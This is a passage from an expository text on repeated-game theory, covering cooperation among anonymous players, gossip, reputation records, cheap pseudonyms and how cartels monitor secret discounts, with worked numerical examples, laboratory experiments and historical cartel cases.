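Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that cooperation among anonymous players breaks down in large populations if each player has a small independent chance ε of being someone who always defects, rather than defecting only by mistake. Once the population is large enough, the average payoff in every equilibrium is close to that of permanent defection, however patient the players are.

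The proof is short. With 10,000 players and an ε of 1%, about 100 players always defect, though by chance the number will often be ten higher or lower. If an ordinary player decides to defect every time, the effect is the same as adding one more committed defector. Having 101 is almost as likely as having 100, so the others cannot reserve a severe punishment for the extra one. Always defecting therefore brings almost no additional punishment, and it gives a higher payoff in every match. An equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, which requires defecting nearly all the time.

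If players do recognise each other, two who meet often can use grim trigger between themselves and ignore everyone else. With 1,000 players, though, a given pair meets about once in a thousand periods, so at g = 0.5 this arrangement needs a δ of at least 0.998. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that cooperation collapses again when pairs meet too rarely, meaning that (1 − δ) × N is large.

This is because each player learns only one bit of information per period, namely whether its partner cooperated. It needs roughly N bits, and so about N periods, to identify the defectors among N players. At δ = 0.99, a punishment 1,000 periods away carries less than 0.01% of the weight of an immediate one. Showing everyone the latest actions of ten randomly chosen players each period would speed up identification, but any fixed number of extra observations is too few once the population is large enough.

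*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) reaches a related conclusion using a condition from research on data privacy. The condition holds if a change in one player's action can barely change the probability of anything the players observe. If no such change can move any probability by more than half a percentage point, a player with a future worth 10 to lose expects to lose at most 0.05 through punishment for misconduct. The player therefore resists only very small temptations. Pai and colleagues show that, for a fixed discount factor, play in every period must stay close to what would happen in a single meeting.

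### Gossip

Players can supply the missing information by talking. If partners can tell each other before every dealing what they think of each of the other players, the number of bits they exchange grows with the population. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that this communication restores a folk theorem as long as (1 − δ) × log N is small, the same condition as for contagion without committed defectors. Gossip spreads through the population much as defection did, but it identifies the offender, so the others can keep cooperating with each other.

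Players must also want to pass on what they know truthfully. Suppose three traders deal with each other in pairs. Each relationship has a future worth 1 to each side, and cheating a partner gains 1.4. Everyone is honest as long as a cheater would lose both of its relationships, worth 2 in total. Now suppose one trader cheats a second, and the rule is that cheaters are expelled for ever. The victim has only its relationship with the third trader left, which is worth 1. It does better to say nothing and cheat the third trader, who still trusts it, for 1.4 than to report the cheating and keep the relationship worth 1.

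Nageeb Ali and David Miller showed in 2016 that permanent ostracism fails to produce honest reports for this kind of reason, while temporary ostracism can succeed. If the cheat will eventually return, the victim still has that relationship to lose, so it has more reason to stay honest. Steffen Lippert and Giancarlo Spagnolo had reached a similar conclusion about contagion in 2011. A player who sees a defection has no incentive to warn others if the breakdown in cooperation will be permanent, but can have one if cooperation will resume.

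Players may also make false accusations, and how much harm a liar can do depends on the routes that news can take. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to their neighbours. It shows that a folk theorem holds for any number of players if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. In such a network, every two players lie on a common loop, so news can travel by a route that avoids a player who suppresses or falsifies it. After a defection, everyone learns within a limited time who defected, even if somebody lies about it.

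The supermarket chain's suppliers fail this test if they are connected only through the chain, because any news of the squeeze would then have to pass through the chain itself. A trade association, or a baker who buys jam from the producer, would provide a second route.

### How fast the news travels

The leak probability q measures whether news gets out, but a central player also cares when. Wolitzky derived a formula in 2013 that takes account of both. Each player chooses how much to cooperate, at a cost to itself and a benefit to the others, and sees only some of the others' choices. The most that player i can be induced to spend on cooperation per period is

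aᵢ = (1−δ) × the sum, over all other players j and all future periods t, of δᵗ × πⱼᵢ(t) × fᵢⱼ(aⱼ).

Here πⱼᵢ(t) is the probability that news of i's conduct has reached j within t periods, and fᵢⱼ(aⱼ) is i's gain per period from j's cooperation. The left side is what i would save if it stopped cooperating, and the right side is what it would lose as the others found out and stopped too.

If j is certain to hear after exactly d periods, j's share of the sum is δᵈ × fᵢⱼ(aⱼ). Suppose twenty partners each bring the chain 1 per period, and δ is 0.9. If they all hear of its misconduct in the next period, the chain will spend up to 18 per period on behaving well. If the news takes twenty periods, it will spend up to about 2.4. The chain will spend slightly more if the news is certain to arrive after seven periods than if it has an even chance of arriving after one.

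The formula applies to a player who treats everyone alike. Ali and Miller studied players who deal with one partner at a time. They found that when each player's number of partners is capped, closed groups in which everyone deals with everyone else support the most cooperation, because news has the shortest way to travel. The jam producer is at the other extreme, since it deals with nobody the chain needs.

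### Picking on marginal partners

Even when the news reaches the other players, a strong player may be able to pay them to ignore it. Dean Karlan and colleagues allowed for this in a 2009 model of informal loans. Suppose the chain can gain 2 by squeezing the jam producer, but would lose a relationship worth 0.4. The bakery also deals with the producer and threatens to drop the chain in protest. The bakery's business is worth 5 to the chain, but the bakery values its relationship with the producer at only 0.5. The chain can compensate the bakery for losing that relationship, keep its business, and come out 1.1 ahead.

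A friend's threat therefore protects the producer only up to the value of the weaker of the friend's two relationships. Karlan and colleagues tested this in two shantytown communities in Lima with several hundred residents, using the time people spent together to measure how much they valued each other. As the model predicts, the weakest link in a chain of acquaintances largely determined how much the chain helped someone borrow.

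Marginal partners are also easy to abuse one after another. Suppose the city in Greif, Milgrom and Weingast's model of merchant guilds earns nothing extra from merchants beyond the first 100, and 120 come. If it cheats one merchant a year and loses only that merchant each time, it can continue for twenty years before losing another merchant would reduce its income.

Historians and economists disagree about whether merchants needed guilds, and what the guilds were for. According to Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Ellison thought that Kandori's theorem cast doubt on a related claim, that medieval trade fairs and the Maghribi traders of the Mediterranean depended on institutions that spread information about reputations. If contagion can keep strangers honest, the traders might have managed without such institutions. This objection has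 less force against the theory of guilds, because contagion works among equals who can all cheat one another. A merchant robbed by the city gains nothing by robbing the next merchant, and does the city little harm.

The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged this view more directly in 2011. She argued that merchant guilds mainly secured exclusive privileges for their members, which rulers granted in return for revenue and support. An embargo could then be a fight over privileges as much as over safety. The events in Bruges don't show which explanation is right, since a city that gives in to an embargo may be conceding either privileges or better protection.

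### Strangers in the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs tested whether the cooperation that Kandori proved possible actually develops. In 28 sessions at the University of Pittsburgh, 344 students played a prisoner's dilemma that paid 20 cents each for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection, and 30 for defecting on a cooperator, who got nothing. After every round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. Some students kept the same partner throughout a game, and others met a random member of their group in every round. With these payoffs, contagion could in theory sustain full cooperation in any group of up to 30.

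Cooperation did not last among students matched at random in groups of 14. Knowing nothing about their partners, they started by cooperating 43% of the time, about as often as students in fixed pairs, but over all rounds they cooperated only 7.5% of the time. Students in fixed pairs cooperated more than half the time, and did so more as they gained experience. Random groups of six cooperated no more than groups of 14, and groups that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs stopped almost at once when the experimenters began to mix them. Cooperation stayed below 20% even when students were told what their new partner had done in the previous round.

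Most of these students were willing to cooperate if enough others did so first, but too few did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked students how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves in a single game. Between half and four fifths of the students in each session named a number, typically around eight.

Camera and Casari got a very different result from 160 students at Purdue University, who met at random in groups of four with a 95% chance of another round. The experimenters varied what the students could see and do:

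| What students could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only their own dealings | 59.5% |
| See every action in the group, without names | 58.6% |
| See only their own dealings, but pay 5 points to take 10 from a partner | 74.2% |
| See every action in the group, with names | 81.5% |

Among students who saw only their own dealings, cooperation rose from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two. Camera and Casari suggest that smaller groups, longer games and a weaker temptation to defect explain the contrast with Duffy and Ochs's experiment in Pittsburgh. Relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, defecting on a cooperator brought in only a third as much as in Duffy and Ochs's game. Group size seems the least convincing of the three explanations, since groups of six and 14 behaved alike in Pittsburgh, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

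Learning who had defected helped the Purdue students a great deal, but learning only that somebody in the group had defected did not. This fits the counting argument, in which players need information about particular people. But the students used the names mainly to defect on those who had cheated them personally, and they tended to disregard how a partner had treated others.

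## Records of a new partner's past conduct

A bakery about to sign its first contract with the supermarket chain has never dealt with the chain and may know nobody who has. It can still consult a record, meaning any information about a new partner's past conduct, such as a credit history or online ratings. Most records show what somebody did but not why. Suppose the chain squeezes the jam producer, who retaliates with a season of watery jam. A wholesaler that looks up the producer will find a delivery of bad jam, as it would for a cheat. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, notes that players who know nothing about their partner's earlier partners cannot tell cheaters from punishers. If they avoid both, players who retaliate lose potential partners.

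Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, call a record first-order if it depends only on the player's own actions, and second-order if it also depends on what the partner did in each interaction. They give eBay as an example of a first-order system. On Airbnb, users can also look up the feedback a prospective partner left about others, which is a form of second-order information.

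### What a bad mark must cost

A first-order record gives a player the same bad mark for every defection, whoever the victim was. A player will cooperate with cooperators and still punish defectors only if a mark lowers its future payoffs by more than g, the gain from cheating a cooperator, but by less than ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector. With g = 2 and ℓ = 2.5, a mark that lowers them by 2.2 achieves both. If ℓ were 1.5, no mark could, because any player willing to take a mark for punishing a defector would also take one for cheating a cooperator. Clark and colleagues prove that when g is at least ℓ, the only equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers its own action is permanent defection. In their examples, g is below ℓ for firms that compete on price and usually above ℓ for firms that compete on quantity.

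*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) showed that a large community can cooperate with first-order records. In one version, two players cooperate only if neither has ever defected. A recorded defection then lowers a player's future payoff by δ/(1−δ), which lies between 2 and 2.5 only if δ is between 0.667 and 0.714. More patient players would value a clean record too much to punish anybody. They can solve this by interleaving several games, as Sekiguchi's two players did. At δ = 0.95, seven interleaved games reduce the effective discount factor to about 0.70. *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation* (Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse, 2021) gives the general condition as δ ≥ g(1+ℓ)/[(1+g)ℓ], or δ ≥ 0.933 here.

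Takahashi's other equilibrium works even if g exceeds ℓ. Players ignore their own past and, as in Ely and Välimäki's equilibria, are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that this equilibrium fails if looking up a record costs even a tiny amount, because an indifferent player has no reason to pay for information about its partner. Awaya restores cooperation by adding cheap talk, meaning costless, non-binding messages.

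### Committed players and recording errors

In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) add a few commitment types, which makes a player with more past defections more likely to defect again. If g is greater than ℓ, defecting gains a player the most against a partner who is likely to cooperate, so players defect against partners with good records and cooperation collapses.

If g is less than ℓ, cooperation can survive as long as each player sees at least two of its partner's past actions, drawn at random. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more, and some also defect after seeing exactly one. If players see only one action, g must also be at most 1. Some partners still cooperate with a player they have seen defect, so a larger g would make it worthwhile to always defect.

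Clark and colleagues reach a stricter condition because their records contain occasional errors. Suppose everyone uses Takahashi's version of grim trigger and an error puts a bad mark on an honest player. Each clean partner who meets that player defects and gets a mark too, so marks stay rare only if a marked player has, on average, less than one further dealing that counts. But a clean record is worth only 1 per such dealing, so its total value is less than 1 and cannot deter a temptation of 2.

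Some players, whom Clark and colleagues call supercooperators, can stop marks from spreading by cooperating even with defectors. When g is 2, supercooperators must make up less than a third of the population, because otherwise a newcomer would do better to defect for life. Cooperation then requires ℓ to be above 6. In general, it requires g < ℓ and either g < 1 or ℓ > g + g², provided that two partners never settle for an outcome when both would prefer another they could sustain.

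The two models therefore give different results for the game with g = 2 and ℓ = 2.5. Heller and Mohlin's players are extremely patient, see a few scattered actions, and may randomise after a single defection. This setting resembles gossip, whereas Clark and colleagues' model is closer to a rating system that keeps every entry and sometimes records one incorrectly.

### What the other party did

According to Clark and colleagues, second-order records can support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if players live long and errors are rare. Players start in good standing and cooperate with others in good standing. Players in bad standing always defect, and everyone defects on them. Because both players see both records, a player who is about to be punished knows it and defects too. A justified punishment therefore appears as mutual defection, which does not affect a player's standing. Coercion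 does affect it, because it appears as a defection on a cooperator.

The jam producer can benefit from this distinction only if the chain is still misbehaving when the producer retaliates. If the chain pays promptly the next season and receives watery jam, the wholesaler sees the producer defect against a cooperator. This can happen often in Heller and Mohlin's model, because players do not know which of their past actions a partner has seen, and so may cooperate with someone who is about to punish them.

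The consequences depend on how much punishment is necessary. With g = 2 and ℓ = 2.5, a cooperator whose partner defects gets −2.5 instead of 1, a loss of 3.5. To deter a defection that gains 2, later partners must respond with an average of at least 0.57 defections. Each of these is also a defection on a cooperator and provokes another 0.57, and so on, for a total of about 1.33 punishments per original offence. Someone who has defected on a cooperator is then more likely to be a punisher than a cheat. Partners who realise this have less reason to defect on such a player, which removes the deterrent.

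Heller and Mohlin find that this happens whenever g is above (ℓ+1)/2, which is 1.75 here. They find the same threshold when records show only that a dealing ended in conflict, not who was to blame. In this game, adding the partner's action to the record can therefore destroy cooperation that a sample of the player's actions alone would support, because people who see only those actions cannot make allowances for punishers. The best record Heller and Mohlin consider shows only how a player treated partners who cooperated, and it supports cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma.

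| What a new partner sees | Model | Condition for cooperation | Met at g = 2, ℓ = 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past actions, without errors | Takahashi, grim trigger | g < ℓ | Yes, if δ ≥ 0.933 |
| All past actions, without errors | Takahashi, indifferent players | Any g and ℓ | Yes, if players are patient enough |
| One past action | Heller and Mohlin | g < ℓ and g ≤ 1 | No |
| Two or more past actions | Heller and Mohlin | g < ℓ | Yes |
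| All past actions, with rare errors | Clark and colleagues | g < ℓ, and g < 1 or ℓ > g + g² | No |
| A sample of actions by both parties | Heller and Mohlin | g < (ℓ+1)/2 | No |
| All actions by both parties, with rare errors | Clark and colleagues | Any g and ℓ | Yes |
| A sample of actions against cooperators | Heller and Mohlin | Any g and ℓ | Yes |

A summary of each player's standing can protect the jam producer even if the producer retaliates while the chain is cooperating. Kamei and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Stahl in which green players turned purple if they defected on a green player, but stayed green if they defected on a purple one. The squeeze would turn the chain purple, so the producer could retaliate and stay green. But whoever assigns the colours must know the chain's colour at the time, which depends on the colours of its earlier partners, which in turn depend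 on the colours of their own earlier partners. In *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky object that models based on social standing are not robust to changes in what players know. A wholesaler who sees only a colour also can't check the judgement behind it.

Victims who can refuse to deal do not need such an elaborate record. Nobody gains by walking away from a cooperative partner, so the community can ignore refusals and punish only defections. Clark and colleagues show that first-order records then suffice. A player who cannot leave has to retaliate by defecting, and so looks like a cheat. The player could prove good faith by publicly giving up some profit. With g = 2 and ℓ = 2.5, defecting and giving up 2.2 leaves a player worse off than cooperating if the partner cooperates, but better off if the partner defects.

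Stahl's colours increased cooperation, but records did not clearly help in Kamei and colleagues' experiment with 192 students at Osaka University. Students were randomly paired within groups of four, with g = 1/3, ℓ = 2/3 and a 14/15 chance of another round. They cooperated 52% of the time without records, 51% when they saw their partner's last five actions, and 59% when they also saw what that partner's opponents had done in those rounds, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Many students responded to the records, but more than 15% in each condition seemed to defect whatever they saw. In such small groups, contagion could sustain cooperation without records, so theory did not predict that records would help.

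### Erased entries

Unlike the models discussed so far, Harry Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* lets players change their own records. New partners see the signals a player has disclosed, but not how many dealings the player has had or when they took place. Pei compares this to Yelp, where restaurants sometimes bribe customers to remove bad reviews. He cites a finding by Nosko and Tadelis that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found far more dissatisfied buyers. Some of these buyers had kept quiet for reasons other than bribes, such as fear of a bad rating in return.

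A player who can erase today's signal can always keep yesterday's record, so its prospects never get worse. The community can then motivate the player to cooperate only by improving its prospects each time it does, and those prospects cannot improve forever. Once they reach their maximum, the player always defects. If players live long, either most of them have reached this point or they rarely cooperated before reaching it.

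Pei considers only equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs. He finds that players with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation, but only if g is greater than ℓ, the reverse of the usual condition for first-order records. In his construction, "juniors" have never cooperated and "seniors" have done so at least once. Seniors defect on everyone, so a good record identifies a player who is about to defect. Juniors always cooperate with seniors to become seniors. Juniors must therefore be willing to give up ℓ to cooperate with a known defector, but unwilling to cooperate with everybody, which would often mean giving up g.

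Even a complete record may fail to deter occasional misconduct. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) studies customers who see how often a firm shirked in its last K periods, but not when. If the firm shirks every tenth period and K is 10, each customer sees one lapse and estimates a chance of about 10% that the firm will shirk this period, so she may reasonably keep trusting it. If the record is longer, more customers see each lapse, but each of them has less reason to react to it.

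### Cheap new names

A player who cannot erase a bad entry may be able to abandon the name attached to it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model a population in which newcomers replace a share α of players each period. Players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1, and anyone can freely take a new name. If newcomers were treated the same as established players, a player could cheat, change its name and start again.

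The remedy is to have newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect in return. With α = 0.1 and a large population, established players must defect in about 58% of these meetings to make changing names unprofitable. An honest newcomer then expects a payoff of about −0.05 in its first period, instead of 1. It recovers half of the loss on average by later defecting against other newcomers, but is still about 0.53 worse off over an expected life of ten periods. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better when the population is large and players sometimes make mistakes. They mention that when people trade cards for the game *Magic*, the one without a reputation has to send a card first.

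An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person a single permanent name in each "social arena". Encryption keeps the intermediary from knowing which name belongs to whom. The same arrangement might let software agents keep stable identities. A central player can't replace a name that has a bad reputation within one arena, but can still use different names in different arenas. If jam and bread were separate arenas, the chain could have a bad reputation in one and a good reputation in the other.

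### Reading a record with gaps

A bakery that knows the chain can leave out entries should be suspicious of a short record. Suppose the bakery knows that the chain had 20 suppliers last year and could get a reference from every satisfied one. If the chain shows 13 references, the bakery can infer that the other seven suppliers were dissatisfied, since the chain would otherwise have shown their references. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom used this kind of reasoning in 1981 to explain why a party with verifiable information may disclose all of it.

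The inference is weaker when satisfied suppliers often don't bother to give references. Suppose the bakery thinks there is a 10% chance that the chain squeezed five of the 20 suppliers, and that squeezed suppliers never give references. If 90% of satisfied suppliers give one, a total of 13 references raises the bakery's estimate to about 94%. If only half give one, a total of eight is slightly more than a coercive chain would expect and slightly fewer than an honest one would, so it raises the estimate only to about 15%.

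If the bakery doesn't know how many suppliers there were, it can't tell whether 13 references came from 14 dealings or from 50. Pei notes that the argument for full disclosure doesn't apply when the audience doesn't know how much evidence exists. The bakery could distrust every short record, but that would hurt honest newcomers, as dues do. A published count of completed dealings would distinguish a newcomer from a chain that hides complaints, because both would have few references but only the chain would have many dealings.

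Even an accurate count covers only dealings under the name the bakery looks up. A squeeze carried out under a separate name is missing from the chain's own record, which still looks complete.

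## Secret discounts and the stability of cartels

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices above the competitive level. Each member promises not to undercut the agreed price, but it sells to many buyers in private, and the other members have no record they can check for discounts. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that a cartel's success depends mainly on its ability to detect such discounts. A firm gains little from a discount that the others know about, because they will match it.

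### Inferring a discount from lost customers

A rival may hear about a discount from the buyer. Buyers sometimes reveal a low offer to get other sellers to match it, but they also invent offers, and they learn to keep quiet if talking ends the discount. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, it has a 63% chance of hearing about at least one out of 100, and will almost certainly hear about at least one out of 1,000. Secret discounts are therefore practical only for a few large buyers. Stigler predicted that cartel members would charge small shops the agreed price but undercut it for chain stores.

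If nobody discloses a secret discount, a firm can only infer it from the customers it loses. Suppose ten sellers share 100 equal buyers, and each buyer returns to its usual seller with a probability of 90%. A seller with ten regular customers loses one per round on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. In Stigler's calculation, it suspects cheating if its losses are more than one standard deviation above average and a single rival has also gained unusually many of those customers. Chance alone produces this combination about one time in ten. A cheat that stays just below this threshold for suspicion can raise its sales by 5.4% with customers taken from each rival, or by about 49% from all nine. The table gives this total gain for other cases.

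| Buyers shared by ten sellers | 90% of buyers return | 70% of buyers return |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 74% |
| 200 | 32% | 50% |
| 400 | 22% | 34% |

Cheating is harder to hide when each seller has more buyers, because random gains and losses of customers average out. It is harder to infer when buyers switch often, and harder still when many are new, because a new buyer who goes to a rival doesn't show up as a lost customer. Stigler therefore expected cartels to do badly in construction, where the buyers keep changing, unless the contracts go to public tender. When a government opens sealed bids in public and announces every bidder's name and price, undercutting is easy to detect. Sellers can also pool what they know. If the nine rivals in the first example combine their figures, the cheat's undetected gain falls from 49% to about 29%, although one member of the pool may itself be the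 cheat.

Stigler had only limited evidence for this theory. In 1939, American steel buyers paid on average between 0.9% and 8.8% less than the list price, depending on the product, and very large buyers got bigger discounts. One of these buyers refused to tell government investigators what it paid because it wanted to protect its suppliers.

### Price wars without a cheat

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modelled a cartel whose members choose how much to produce and then see a single market price. A low price can mean that somebody produced too much or that demand was weak. The members therefore agree on a trigger price. They restrict output until the market price falls below it, compete normally for a fixed time, and then restrict output again.

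Suppose weak demand alone pushes the price below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then has about one war a year. Let collusion earn each member an extra 1 per week, and let the weekly discount factor be 0.998, or about 0.9 over a year. A war then costs a member about 7.9. If producing too much raises the chance of a war from 2.5% to 7.5%, its expected cost is 0.05 × 7.9, or about 0.4. Members therefore keep to the agreement as long as they would gain less than about 0.4 by breaking it.

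In this equilibrium nobody cheats, and every member knows that a low price must come from weak demand. They start a price war anyway, because each of them would overproduce if low prices had no consequences. Members may accept less than the monopoly profit in normal weeks to make price wars rarer and shorter.

Green and Porter showed that recurring price wars may be what holds a cartel together. Economists had often taken these wars as evidence that a cartel was failing, and some had concluded that the authorities did not need to intervene.

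Robert Porter tested this theory in 1983 on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when such agreements were still legal. Using weekly data, he estimated that rates were about 66% higher in cooperative periods than in price wars, while shipments were about a third lower, so revenue was about 11% higher. The wars came about once a year and lasted about ten weeks, as in the example above. He also estimated that a 1% rise in rates reduced shipments by only about 0.8%. A monopolist facing such demand would have charged much more than the cartel did, even in cooperative periods.

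### When each firm sees only its own sales

A trigger price works because all the members see it at the same time. Green and Porter note that a model in which each firm watches its own market share would be closer to Stigler's. In such a model, a firm overlooks the loss of a few customers for the same reason the supermarket chain overlooked one bad jar. This leaves the others free to undercut it.

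Publishing sales figures can solve this problem even if prices stay secret, as in the setting Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied. Under a trigger price, the members cannot tell who overproduced, so they punish everybody. With sales figures, they can see which firm gained, and that firm can compensate the others without a price war.

Pricing algorithms have also reached high prices in simulations without data on rivals' prices or output. In 2021 Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested learning algorithms in a market like Green and Porter's. The algorithms learned to start temporary price wars after low market prices, whether the cause was a defection or weak demand. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai studied algorithms that had data only on their own prices and profits. When profits contained little noise, the algorithms' price experiments became correlated. Each algorithm then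 misestimated how its own price affected its profit, and prices stayed above the competitive level without any punishment. When profits were noisy, prices were close to competitive.

### Sales reports and compensation

When cartel members can't see each other's prices or sales, the cartel often asks them to report their sales. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes two cases from the early 1990s. The five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, set a sales quota for each firm, ranging in 1992 from 6,000 tons for Cheil to 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto. Every month they reported their sales to an Ajinomoto manager, who compiled a scorecard for their quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold too much had to buy lysine from firms that had sold too little. The citric acid cartel had similar rules and also employed Swiss auditors. In 1991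 it decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and the firm apparently did so.

A firm that has to pay for excess sales has a reason to hide them. Ajinomoto concealed 3,500 tons from the lysine cartel's auditors, and one internal memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business". The agreement still largely worked, and Harrington and Skrzypacz's model offers an explanation.

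In the model, each of n firms pays z for every unit it reports selling, and the others share the payment equally. If n is 5 and z is 4, a firm that takes a sale from a rival pays 4 and loses the 1 it would have received if the rival had made the sale. The firm therefore sets its price as if each unit cost 5 more to produce, and the payments alone remove the temptation to undercut.

But hiding a unit would save the firm 4. To deter this, the cartel makes its own collapse slightly more likely when total reported sales are lower. To discourage exaggeration, it also makes collapse more likely if the total exceeds the highest possible demand. This works only if demand is fairly stable, since otherwise honest reports would too often be low. Under simple assumptions, with every level of demand between a minimum and a maximum equally likely, the maximum must be less than n/(n−2) times the minimum,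 where n is the number of firms. That limit is 3 for three firms and about 1.67 for five. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this condition is realistic, because only unexpected changes in demand count and most cartels sell basic commodities. But they found little evidence that real cartels discussed what would make them collapse.

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in 2016 that sales reports can help a cartel even if nobody can check them and no money changes hands. Their argument depends on firms' sales moving together. Suppose two firms each have high sales in half of all periods. While both charge the agreed price, their sales are both high or both low 95% of the time. If one firm secretly cuts its price, the other still has high sales half the time, so it cannot detect the discount from its own figures. But the firm that cut its price can no longer use its own sales to predict its rival's.

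Now suppose both firms report their sales simultaneously and the cartel ends if the reports differ. A firm that keeps to the agreement matches its rival's report 95% of the time if it tells the truth and 5% of the time if it lies. A firm that cheats matches only half the time, whatever it reports. If collusion is worth 1 per period and δ is 0.9, the agreement is worth about 6.9 at the start of each period. Cheating raises the chance of a breakdown by 45 percentage points, which lowers the firm's expected future profit by 0.9 × 0.45 × 6.9, or about 2.8. Without reports, cheating would carry no penalty. Awaya and Krishna identified conditions under which firms of a given patience can earn close to monopoly profits only if they communicate.

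### Information that helps the cheat

Some cartels have deliberately shared less information than they could. The members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator into which each secretly entered its sales, so they learned only the total. In the plasterboard, copper tube and polyethylene cartels, members reported to an intermediary that returned only aggregate figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain this by pointing out that information about rivals also helps a member choose the best moment to cheat.

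Many cartels divide the market so that each member sells only in its home territory. Suppose a member could gain 10 by invading a rival's territory in a good month and 2 in a bad one, and both kinds of month are equally likely. Invading would also lose it 8 in future profit. If the member can't tell which kind of month it is, it expects to gain only 6 from invading, so it stays out. If it sees detailed figures from the rival's market, it can wait for a good month and then invade.

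In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, ten firms know total industry sales, and demand in each territory is either high or low. With their illustrative figures and a 90% chance that demand stays the same from one period to the next, the largest one-period gain from cheating is 10.4. If firms can also see every rival's prices and sales, that gain rises by about a fifth, to 12.7, so firms must be more patient to keep the agreement.

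Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem covers cartels in which more information has no offsetting benefit. In these cartels, members always notice an invasion of their own territory, and they don't need to know about other territories to set their prices. If invasions can go unnoticed, better information also makes cheating easier to detect, and in one of the paper's examples the cartel does best with an intermediate amount of information. Sugaya and Wolitzky found only a weak statistical link between market division and coarse reporting among actual cartels.

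### Publishing prices

Governments sometimes publish prices to help buyers, but sellers can use the same figures to monitor each other. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began to publish the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, where buyers had negotiated confidential discounts. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Baltzer Overgaard found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that an economic upturn explained little of the rise.

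Fernando Luco found that a Chilean rule putting petrol stations' prices online raised their margins by 9% on average. The effect depended on how actively local drivers searched for low prices. When Israel required large supermarket chains to publish their prices in 2015, prices fell by 4–5%, according to Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi. Websites and journalists used the published prices to compare chains. Publication seems most likely to raise prices when a market has few sellers, they had been giving secret discounts, and buyers make little use of the published prices.

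### One seller and competing buyers

Secrecy can also hurt the party that gives the discounts. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole in 1990, and Preston McAfee and Marius Schwartz in 1994, studied a supplier that sells to several competing firms under secret contracts. Each buyer worries that the supplier will offer a rival better terms.

Suppose a supplier with no production costs sells to two shops, A and B, and the retail price is 12 minus the number of units the shops sell. Total revenue is highest, at 36, when the shops sell six units at a price of 6. The supplier would like to sell each shop three units for 18. But once A has signed, the supplier can secretly sell B 4.5 units for 20.25. The retail price then drops to 4.5. B still takes in enough to cover what it paid, but A takes in only 13.5 on goods that cost it 18.

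A can foresee this and will not pay 18. If each shop, whatever its own offer, assumes that its rival has the usual contract, the supplier sells four units to each shop and earns 32. With ten shops it would earn only about 11.9 of the possible 36. The supplier would be better off if the shops could see each other's contracts.

The result depends on what a shop infers from an unusual offer. If B is offered 4.5 units and suspects that A got the same offer, it expects a retail price of 3 and will pay no more than 13.5. The supplier then has no reason to make the offer and can earn the full 36. Hart and Tirole used this problem to explain why a supplier might merge with one of its buyers and restrict sales to the rest.

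A most-favoured-customer clause promises a buyer terms as good as anyone else's. It seems a simpler remedy, but McAfee and Schwartz showed that it can fail. If the clause lets A exchange its contract for B's, A would get 4.5 units for 20.25. With nine units on sale, the retail price would be 3, and A would lose 6.75 instead of the 4.5 it loses under its old contract. A therefore keeps its old contract, and the clause has no effect.

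A clause that guarantees A the lowest price per unit works better. B pays 4.5 per unit and A pays 6, so the supplier owes A a refund of 4.5, which is more than the 2.25 it gained from the secret deal. But A can claim the refund only if it finds out B's price. If the leak probability q is one half, the supplier's best secret deal is to sell B 3.75 units, for an expected gain of about 0.56. In this example, a refund alone stops the cheating completely only if discovery is certain.

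The same kind of clause can help a cartel, because it makes secret discounts expensive. If a seller has promised 20 equal buyers its lowest price, giving one of them a discount of 10 costs it 200 in total. In 1991 the American government began demanding drug makers' best prices for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Fiona Scott Morton found that prices of branded drugs with generic competitors then rose by about 4%, as one would expect if a discount to one hospital could also reduce the maker's Medicaid revenue.

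## Threats and concessions before several audiences

A party that deals with several audiences can also tell them different things. Suppose the supermarket chain tells its bank that profits are high and tells its workers' union that profits are low. The bank and the union each know the chain would say this whether or not it was true, so neither learns anything. If the chain had to make one statement to both, they might have good reason to believe it. Governments face a similar choice in a crisis, when an adversary, allies and voters may all be listening.

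### One statement, two listeners

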